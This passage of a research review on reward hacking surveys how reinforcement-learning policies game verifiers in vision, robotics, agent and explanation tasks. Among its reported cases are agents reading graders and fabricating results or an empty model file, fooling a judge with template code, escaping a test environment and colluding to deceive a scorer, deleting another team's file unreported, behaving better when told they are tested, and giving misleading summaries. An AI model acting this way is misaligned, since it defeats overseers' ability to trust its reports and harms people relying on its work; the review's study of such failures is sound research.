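| Reward rose | 60 | 24 | 12 |
| Reward did not rise | 40 | 6 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The reward curves and overall cheating rates match between the two runs, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 24/60, or 40%, in run A and 12/60, or 20%, in run B. In run A, cheating is more common on the prompts where the policy gained reward than on prompts overall, which suggests that cheating helped it gain reward.

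Some of run A's 24 cheats may predate training. Running the oracle on the starting policy's responses as well would show how many.

Yao and colleagues found that this rate exceeded the overall cheating rate with both R1 and R2, at 2B and at 32B. They report no such result for R3, so the measure adds little to the evidence about visual keywords. For the 2B model with R1, the reward rose while the oracle's average quality score fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. In a separate run on questions about charts, a reward for correct formatting alone grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

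### Does a reliable verifier reverse the effect?

Yao and colleagues also tried a version of R3 in which a judge model replaced the visual keywords. The judge examined the image and the response, then added 1 point if the visible evidence supported the response's main claims, added 0.25 if it supported some of them, and deducted 1 if it supported none. Refusals got zero from this part of the reward. With the judge, cheating on chart questions fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether a visual check helps or hurts.

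This is plausible, since the judge checks what a response claims about the image and is instructed to reject refusals that merely list objects. But the comparison doesn't isolate reliability, because the keyword result comes from safety requests and the judge result from chart questions, and the judge version also dropped the hallucination penalty. Chart questions often have one number as the answer, so the policy may have had less to gain from listing objects in the first place.

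The judge and the oracle were also the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, so if the policy had learned a trick that fooled it during training, the evaluation might have missed the trick too. A better test would run both verifiers on both tasks, with several seeds and an oracle from another model family. The explanation would be much stronger if the judge reduced cheating on safety requests and the keyword verifier increased it on charts.

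An independent result suggests that a judge isn't enough. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, retrained models with Perception-R1, which rewards responses that agree with annotations of the image. Across seven benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.8% and the 7-billion-parameter model 41.3%, compared with 35.2% and 42.0% for GRPO with only an answer check. The differences are small, and benchmark accuracy can't show whether the policy hacked the reward or learned less.

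### Checking whether the visual evidence is useful

Another approach rewards visual evidence only if it helps answer the question. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the policy describe the image separately from its reasoning. They then gave the question and the description to a text-only model. The policy received an extra reward if that model reached the right answer.

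Listing objects rarely works here. If the question asks for a cost limit in a contract, the description must contain the amount. The policy could still write its final answer into the description for the text-only model to copy. Unlike adding keywords, though, this earns a reward only if the answer is right.

On V*, a test of finding small details in images, accuracy was 79.7% with the answer reward alone and 83.1% with the description reward added. It reached 86.6% when Wang and colleagues also changed the penalties for wrong answers to protect useful descriptions and penalise useless ones more. Accuracy on reasoning tests barely changed. Wang and colleagues' method is the closest successful counterpart to R3, because it also adds credit for visual evidence to an answer reward. However, this comparison does not measure cheating.

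The text-only model used as the check also made mistakes. Human annotators judged 339 of 979 descriptions insufficient to answer the question, and the model passed 44 of those (13%). It rejected 90 of the 640 sufficient ones (14%). So a visual check can help even if it makes many errors on ordinary responses.

Zhang and colleagues tested perception with questions instead of descriptions. In their method, PEARL, another model prepares a checklist of simple questions about each image, with short answers that a program can check. The policy answers the checklist five times, separately from the main problem. If it gets every question wrong every time, PEARL skips the main problem. Otherwise, PEARL multiplies the advantages on the main problem by the average checklist score, capped at 0.5. It also rewards the checklist answers, at a tenth of the weight.

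Yao and colleagues recommend gates of this kind. But PEARL's gate applies to a whole problem, not to individual responses, so it mainly controls how much each problem influences training. If the policy does well on the checklist, a response that then reaches the right answer from a misreading keeps its advantage over the others.

PEARL's improvement seems to have come more from practice at reading images than from the gate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% on six benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 47.9% with PEARL, but only 44.8% when they set the weight on checklist answers to zero. A longer checklist drawn from detailed descriptions of each image lowered PEARL's average to 45.5%. This fits the explanation that R3 failed because it gave credit for visible things that weren't tied to the question.

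The benefit may also depend on how much weight the checklist gets. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1 cut PEARL's gain over GRPO from 3.7 points to 1.0. When Cho and colleagues trained a whole 3-billion-parameter model on both checklists and answers, its accuracy was 34.0%, below the 35.2% from answers alone. When they used checklists to train only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numerical features, and answers to train the rest, accuracy rose to 37.2%.

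A reward can also depend on where a model locates something in an image. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark errors in images by drawing a box around each one, and a program scored the overlap with the correct box. These models were about as accurate as models rewarded by a judge for written explanations, with scores of 0.661 and 0.662 for one pair and 0.671 and 0.670 for another. A model can't earn the overlap reward just by naming an object. The researchers say this kind of reward prevents reward hacking, but they didn't test it with an attack.

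### Penalising answers that don't depend on the video

A developer can test whether the answer changes when the evidence does, instead of rewarding mentions of evidence. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, then shuffled the frames and asked again. The added check penalised a correct answer if it stayed the same after the shuffle, on the assumption that the model hadn't used the order of events.

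| Penalty | Answer unchanged after shuffling | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% |

The penalty worked as designed, but it also sharply reduced accuracy. The share of answers that were both correct and dependent on the order of the frames (the second-to-last column minus the last) rose from 4% to 17%, while the share that were correct but ignored the order fell by 40 points. Wrong answers therefore replaced most of the lost shortcut answers.

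The formula helps explain this. A correct, properly formatted answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling earns 0, less than a wrong answer. This is harsh for questions that can be answered from a single frame. A policy can also avoid the penalty by answering erratically, since random answers to five-option questions would stay the same only about 20% of the time.

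Xu attributes most of the lost accuracy to inflation from the shortcut. Even so, the results don't show that the policy's use of the videos rose in proportion to the fall in shortcuts. Fifty training steps with the penalty reduced the rate of unchanged answers to 60% when they began before the shortcut spread, but left it at around 78–88% when they began afterwards. Each of these penalised conditions was run only once.

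### Combining rewards for generated images

In image generation, the verifier must judge the picture itself. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on rewards from a model of human preferences, an object detector, or both. The preference reward alone led to garish, oversaturated pictures, while the detector reward alone led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining them gave steadier progress, but the pictures still had distorted objects, duplicated limbs and unnatural colours.

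The two rewards covered different parts of the task, but both were poor at detecting these defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one defective one. With ties counted as half, the preference model scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs and the detector did so in 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither reward could therefore do much to correct the other's mistakes on defects.

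Hong and colleagues then added a third check for the defects. They refined a prompt for a vision-language model on about 200 example images and used the model's estimated probability that an image had no defects as a reward. This check scored the clean picture higher 80% of the time. For the smaller of two generators, GPT-4o's average realism score was 0.45 with the preference reward alone, 0.48 with the detector added and 0.58 with all three. Adding the third check lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52, which the researchers consider an acceptable trade-off for less exaggerated colour.

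Here, each addition improved realism. The third helped most because it detected a failure the existing rewards missed, whereas R3 gave a bonus for keywords that a bad response could easily contain.

### Robots that act on the wrong object

A similar weakness affects rewards that judge a robot from camera images. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a vision model called Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 points, but failures in which the policy opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's exact record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

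Most failed attempts got low scores because they made little visible progress, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Luo and colleagues fixed this by rendering each attempt again with objects not named in the instruction back in their original positions, so an attempt that moved only the wrong drawer showed no progress. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. The experiment compares alternative rewards rather than testing an added check, but it shows how a visual verifier can reinforce the right kind of action on the wrong object while success also rises.

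An imperfect verifier can also mislead a robot when no training is involved. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a policy fixed and used a simulator to choose among its proposed actions. They deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects. Across 60 tasks, using the flawed simulator to choose among 75 actions, instead of taking the first, still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%.

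The flawed check helped on average, though less than an accurate one. In some groups of tasks, choosing from more candidates gave worse results. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so they are weaker evidence than the average over all tasks.

More candidates also gave the simulator's errors more chances to affect which action was chosen. Khattar and colleagues used a rule that first discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. With noisy object positions, the number of decisions in which the rule selected an unsafe action that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

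## Agents: checks on actions, tool use and task completion

An agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email program or a command line, and reading the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to message each colleague they are meeting today, wait three minutes, and order a cab if nobody replies. A program can check who received a message and when the agent ordered the cab. It can't easily check whether the agent asked the right question, because many wordings would be acceptable, so a judge model usually grades the text. Because success or failure is clear only at the end of the task, some developers also reward intermediate steps that seem to lead towards success.

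These checks mostly examine different things, so one often can't catch what another misses. If only the judge reads the messages, a policy that can fool the judge can write anything in them, no matter how strict the checks on recipients and times.

### Gaia2: a judge fooled by code, and the check that stopped it

*Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta, gives agents tasks on a simulated smartphone. For each task, human annotators recorded the shortest sequence of actions that completes it, counting only actions that change something, such as sending an email. The agent's score doesn't depend on how much it searches or reads.

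The verifier first checks that the agent used each state-changing tool as often as the annotators did. It then tries to match every reference action to one of the agent's. A match has to pass several gates:

- Fields such as the identity of the email being answered must be exactly the same.
- A judge model must find the free text equivalent to the reference text.
- The agent must already have completed any action that this one depends on.
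- A timed action must come no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

An attempt fails if any reference action is unmatched. On 450 attempts labelled by hand, 99% of those the verifier accepted were real successes. This fell to 53% when the same judge model received all the actions and criteria at once, without the exact checks.

The exact checks verify the least on search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. The only reference action in these tasks is the message that gives the answer, so the agent passes the tool-count check by sending one message, and the rest of the verdict depends on the judge. When Meta's researchers used an early version of the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learned to cheat on these tasks.

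It did so by putting increasingly complex code into its message. In the published example, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Where the contact's name should have been, the agent wrote a long run of nested template commands, with conditions about attendees and event counts, and the judge accepted it. The trick doesn't depend on the question, so the policy could reuse it on any search task, much as the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment reused a stray bracket.

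The judge introduced this loophole only in comparison with a stricter method, such as the one used in the earlier GAIA benchmark. GAIA required the final answer to match the reference exactly, so a message full of code would fail. Gaia2's judge can accept correct answers that are worded differently, but that flexibility also allowed the false positives. Adding the judge couldn't create false positives compared with using Gaia2's exact checks alone, because it was an additional requirement and any message to the user would already pass a search task without it.

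The researchers then added another soft check, which assessed the style of the message regardless of the task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The style check probably rejected few honest answers, because a reply to a user about their friends or calendar rarely needs template code.

A similar repair failed in mathematics, where the policy got around Cheng and colleagues' repetition check by using near-synonyms. A style check is harder to evade this way because it can reject code in many forms. It is also easier to apply, since the judge only has to notice that a message contains code, whereas the original judge had to work out what the code meant to compare the message with the reference answer.

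*Gaia2* describes this episode in one paragraph, with one example. It doesn't report how often the agent cheated, how long the follow-up training lasted, how many runs there were or how many honest messages the style check rejected. The result is good evidence that an added gate can close a particular loophole, but it can't show how long the gate would keep working.

Strict matching also fails an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the reference, even if the user wouldn't mind. An agent that adds an event in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake fails too, because the verifier checks the whole sequence of changes, not just the final state. The researchers wanted this check partly for safety, because some mistakes matter even when the agent later undoes them.

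### Rewarding steps towards success

Gaia2 gives no partial credit, so a long attempt with one wrong action gets the same reward as no attempt. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a scorer to reward the agent at every turn. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 30 actions to do a household job, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet.

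Unlike Cheng and colleagues' step scorer, which learned from human labels, Choudhury's learned from outcomes. A policy first played 10,000 games. For each situation s and action a that came up, the scorer's target was

Q(s, a) = average of (r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …)

The average covers all games in which the agent took action a in situation s. The reward at turn t is r_t, which is usually zero until the game ends, and γ is a discount that makes later success count for less. Choudhury then trained a language model to predict these targets. He trained the policy to prefer actions with high predictions, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

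A perfect scorer of this kind would be hard to exploit, because it would measure an action's real chance of leading to success. A polite remark that achieves nothing would score no better than the position it leaves the agent in. But that chance has to be estimated from limited data. Leaving the discount aside, if ten games passed through an action and six ended in success, the target is 0.6. If only one game passed through it and that game happened to succeed, the target is 1. A situation includes everything that has happened so far, so many late situations occur only once. Training then steers the policy towards actions the scorer rates highly, including those it overrates.

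In one run, the policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury suggests that failures like this can happen when the policy moves too far from the behaviour the scorer was trained on, or when the scorer was trained on too few games.

Replacing the scorer regularly helped with the first problem. Choudhury repeated the procedure three times, each time training a new scorer on 10,000 games played by the latest policy. On 134 unfamiliar games, the success rate rose from 64.9% before training to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Within each round, the gains levelled off as the policy began to exploit the current scorer, and the next scorer allowed further progress. The method also uses an oracle, real task success on validation games, to choose which policy to keep.

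Choudhury also tried to detect the problem with an ensemble of several scorers trained on different parts of the data. Their scores should differ on an action that only one of them overrates. But all their scores rose during training, so the ensemble did not reveal the problem. The scorers probably shared the same gaps because their data all came from the same set of games. Wong and colleagues found something similar in code, where judges not used in training also became less accurate as the policy adapted.

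As in mathematics, the scorers were more useful for choosing among outputs than for training. When the first trained policy proposed 16 actions at each turn and the scorer picked one, the success rate rose from 73.9% to 84.3%. The gain shrank to 2.9 points for the final policy, partly because there was less room to improve and partly, Choudhury believes, because of over-optimisation.

The process reward replaced the outcome reward in the policy's updates, so these runs don't measure the effect of adding a process reward to an outcome reward. They show that a score built entirely from real outcomes can still diverge from them. A developer who adds such a score as a bonus needs to keep measuring task success separately, which takes a lot of compute when each attempt takes many turns.

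### When the agent can read its grader

Many test environments keep the grading script, or notes about the answers, in the same workspace as the agent's files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how 13 models behaved in such an environment. The tasks were processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. A program outside the workspace recomputed the answers on hidden data, and separate rules checked the agent's logged actions for exploits, so an attempt could be marked both correct and exploitative.

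One task asked for certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found an index that the task description hadn't mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two calls. The answers were correct, so no check of the output alone could have caught the shortcut.

In another task, the agent had to train a model and report its performance. The checking script checked only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without the usual fine-tuning first, read the script, invented three plausible numbers and saved an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to produce a valid submission in the time available. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification,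 so a monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%.

Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. It now varied intermediate results at random, verified each step, enforced stricter output formats while protecting the grading files, and gave the agent access to fewer files. Averaged over all models and tasks, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Applied alone, the stricter formats and file protection cut exploits the most, by 41.5%, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%. All four changes together cut them by 87.7%, which is consistent with the changes blocking different exploits. When the log task no longer included the index, o3 did the search itself.

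Some of these changes add checks, and others remove an opportunity to cheat. Removing an opportunity has the advantage of creating no new score to exploit, but it depends on the barrier holding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Instructions are an even weaker barrier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the research institute MIRI, reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

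Nobody trained a model against Thaman's graders, so the audit measures how readily existing models take a shortcut, not what they would learn if training rewarded the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that examine verification errors by training agents, and say the evidence comes from audits. The episode in *Gaia2* partly fills that gap, but the paper gives no measurements of it.

### Harder tasks made the same loopholes more attractive

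Thaman also prepared a hard version of each task, with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, misleading extra material, stricter formats and additional hidden checks. The available exploits stayed the same. All 13 models exploited the hard versions more often.

| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
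| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase could be chance for a single model with a rate near zero, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so a shortcut saved more work on the hard tasks. Wu and Tang similarly found that cheating returned sooner when honest reward was scarce.

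The results on the hard versions are weak evidence that stricter checks could backfire here, as they might in code, if they make honest work harder and leave the exploit open. But Thaman also changed the amount of data and the time limits, so the increase can't be attributed to the checks alone.

A second result also suggests that agents turn to shortcuts once they can't confirm an honest answer, as Thaman proposes. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits were rare in chains of one or two, grew moderately up to four, and jumped at five. The fifth task in each chain is the first that the grader scores on data the agent can't see. On earlier tasks, the agent can test its own work before submitting it. The exploit rate levelled off at six and seven, whereas it should have kept climbing if longer chains simply gave the agent more chances to cheat. Hidden tests are still worth having because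 they catch what visible tests miss, but in training they may need stronger protection around the grader.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited more than DeepSeek-V3 in all four kinds of task, by 13.3 points overall, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself raises the risk. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but V3 learned its later behaviour mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the models differ in everything that followed their initial training.

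### How often current models cheat

All 13 models in that audit are now old. More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and gives the scores for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the table.

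| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

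Some newer models cheat much less than their predecessors. Claude Opus's cheating rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports record cheating by an earlier OpenAI model, while the later GPT-6.2 Sol has one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. The two OpenAI results come from different tests, so they show the direction of the change but not its size.

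Small differences near the top of the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. That one scenario would matter more than the average to a developer about to train the model further, because one reliable exploit is enough for a policy to hack its reward.

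A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt agents into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added line, so awareness of testing doesn't account for the whole improvement.

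On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though Gray Swan found that the two models cheated at the same rate. Environments differ in what tempts a model to cheat, so a rate measured in one is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Fable 5.2 also nearly misled peralice, who was checking its work. A grader had marked some of its runs as cheating, and peralice at first took these for false alarms because the model's account of its solutions looked honest. But the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report it. A judge that reads only an agent's summary of its work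 can therefore reward a cheat that the code or the action log would reveal.

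## Explanations and written answers: checks that give partial credit

Explanations and medical advice are rarely entirely right or wrong, so verifiers for written answers tend to give partial credit, for example for each relevant fact or each point covered. A policy can often get more credit by writing more, even if the answer gets worse. The drop in quality is usually hard to measure because no program can determine exactly how good a written answer is. The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues is an exception because a program can compute exactly which facts settled each decision.

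### Citing the facts behind a decision

Each request, such as an attempt to send an email, has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and the number of earlier violations. The policy reads the request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. A script extracts the features that the explanation cites.

A set of features is a sufficient reason if their values settle the decision regardless of the other features. It is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. The true score of an explanation is

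score = 2PR / (P + R)

minus small penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. P, the precision, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. R, the recall, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best.

One of the flawed verifiers was a sufficiency check, a standard measure in research on explanations. It measures how far the cited features settle the decision but does not measure whether all of them are needed. Late in training with this check, the policy explained one blocked request by saying that an intern with no authentication and read-only access had tried to email personal data and credentials to a public web domain after two earlier violations. That explanation cites eight features, but only three mattered. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so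 its true score is 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or 0.55. Its score on the sufficiency check was 1.00, because the eight features together settle the decision.

Citing only the three relevant features would also have scored 1.00, so padding doesn't beat a perfect explanation, but it does beat an honest one that leaves something out. Suppose four responses in a group cite only two of the three relevant features, and the other four cite eight features including all three. The true scores are 0.8 for the short explanations and 0.55 for the padded ones. The sufficiency check scores the padded ones higher, so they get an advantage of +1 and the short ones get −1, while the true scores would give the opposite signs.

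### When checking the reasons did worse than checking only the decision

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier, starting from a true score of 0.731. The table gives true scores on 96 requests to access-control programs not used in training. Paired numbers come from two seeds.

| Reward | True score after training | Features cited, early → late in training | Steps with no update |
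|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 26 |

The policy trained with the sufficiency check explained decisions less accurately than the one trained with the decision-only verifier, even though only the sufficiency check takes the reasons into account. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so the decision-only verifier usually gave the whole group the same score. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps had no effect on the policy, and its true score stayed close to where it began. The sufficiency check gave responses different scores in most groups, so it could push the policy towards padding.

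The sufficiency check replaced the decision-only verifier in these runs. Adding it to that verifier should have had almost the same effect, because a decision score that is equal for every response cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Monitoring the length of the responses wouldn't have revealed the padding. The explanations got slightly shorter as they cited more features.

A replication weakens the evidence that the sufficiency check is worse than the decision-only verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in another software framework and compared each flawed verifier with an exact-score control. With one random seed, the sufficiency check lowered the true score by 0.083 points and the decision-only verifier lowered it by 0.019. With another seed, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.093 and 0.094. A policy that gets almost no useful signal can still drift,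 and a verifier that scores only the decision can't detect the drift. The evidence that the sufficiency check harms explanations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse than having no check on the reasons.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested every verifier on explanations written from templates, so they knew which features each explanation cited. Some templates were faithful. Others left out relevant features, cited every feature, cited only irrelevant features, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision.

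They used these to measure two properties. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie counts as half an error, so guessing would give 0.5. The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. It is positive if the verifier gives too much credit and negative if it gives too little.

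Suppose there are three explanations of the same decision. The perfect one cites exactly the three relevant features, the incomplete one cites two of them, and the padded one cites all three plus five irrelevant ones. Their true scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.55. If the sufficiency check gives them 1, 0.7 and 1, it correctly ranks the perfect explanation above the incomplete one, but it ties the perfect one with the padded one and ranks the padded one above the incomplete one. The selection error, averaged over the three pairs, is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5, and the signed gap is about +0.12.

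A large gap is harmless if the ranking stays right. A verifier that took 0.3 off every score would have a signed gap of −0.3 and no selection error, and GRPO would train the same policy with it. Something similar happened with a verifier that used an outdated version of the access rules, with one rule missing. It scored the policy more than 0.3 points too low by the end of training, but the true scores were 0.875 and 0.840, in line with the controls.

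The next table compares these properties with the loss in true score relative to the control average of 0.871. The noisy verifiers randomly flip whether each feature counts as cited.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with an update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.158 |
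| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.193, 0.223 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.230 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.006 |

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the pattern as

loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that update the policy. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that gave too much credit and 0.77 for those that gave too little. The same amount of misranking therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier was too generous. With the sufficiency check, s × u was 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 for 15% noise, yet the losses were about the same.

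Their explanation is that a verifier that gives too much credit and ranks explanations poorly pushes the policy towards a particular bad behaviour. Citing every feature is easy, works on every request and earns full marks. A verifier that gives too little credit mostly fails to reward good explanations, which wastes training but doesn't push the policy towards any particular bad behaviour.

The sign of the gap may not fully explain this difference, though. The verifiers that gave too little credit and did serious damage all made random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger. A verifier that consistently undervalued one kind of good explanation might do more harm. Experiments with random errors of both kinds also disagree about which kind is worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Rad in which a policy trained on code scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when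 most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that found false negatives more damaging on grade-school mathematics.

In a single run, training with a language model as the judge went about as well as training with the exact score. The researchers had expected the policy to exploit the judge, which at the start of training scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 on average, well above their true score of 0.731. But the judge ranked the template explanations well and was slightly too strict on them.

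### What the replication confirmed

The replication compared the sufficiency check with an exact-score control ten times across two model families. The check reduced the true score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the policy always cited more features than its control. The check also scored the policy above its true score every time. The recall-only verifier, which likewise has no penalty for irrelevant features, reduced the true score even more, by 0.122.

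The sufficiency check caused an average drop of 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the difference: the number of trained parameters, their numerical precision and the numerical precision of the base model. None of these explained it. Random noise at 15%, which had been as harmful as the sufficiency check in the original runs, caused a drop of less than 0.02 in the new ones.

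The constants in the formula also fell, to 0.565 for generous verifiers and 0.175 for strict ones. Their ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the replication supports the direction of the difference but doesn't estimate its size precisely. The formula is useful for comparing verifiers within one setup, but not for forecasting a loss in another.

A separate test showed how an overall score can hide padding. The model trained with the sufficiency check explained decisions under five real access policies it had never seen. Its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested. The untrained model scored 0.728, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trained model's recall was 0.965 because it cited nearly everything, and its precision was slightly below the untrained model's. The scoring formula happened to favour citing a lot on these policies.

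### A rule that must survive new names

A stricter check on explanations can also remove a shortcut. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that separates them. Many rules can be correct, so the usual verifier runs the answer on the given trains and checks whether each one gets the right label, rather than comparing the answer with a reference rule.

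A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues' stricter check runs the same answer on a copy of the problem with every train and car renamed but colours and other attributes unchanged. A list of trains fails on the copy because it uses the old names, while a real rule still works.

Suppose train0 goes east and pulls car0, which is red and short. Train1 goes west and pulls car1, which is blue and long. In the copy, the trains are called t1 and t2 and their cars c1 and c2.

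| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | Passes | Fails |
| A train goes east if it has a short car | Passes | Passes |

The third answer is worded like a rule but is really a list. Helff and colleagues found both kinds of list in the answers of real models. The last row shows a limit of the method. If the true rule is about colour, the rule about length is wrong, but we can only find that out by testing it on more trains.

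Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the label-only verifier and the other with the stricter one. In the label-only run, scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The label-only score then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

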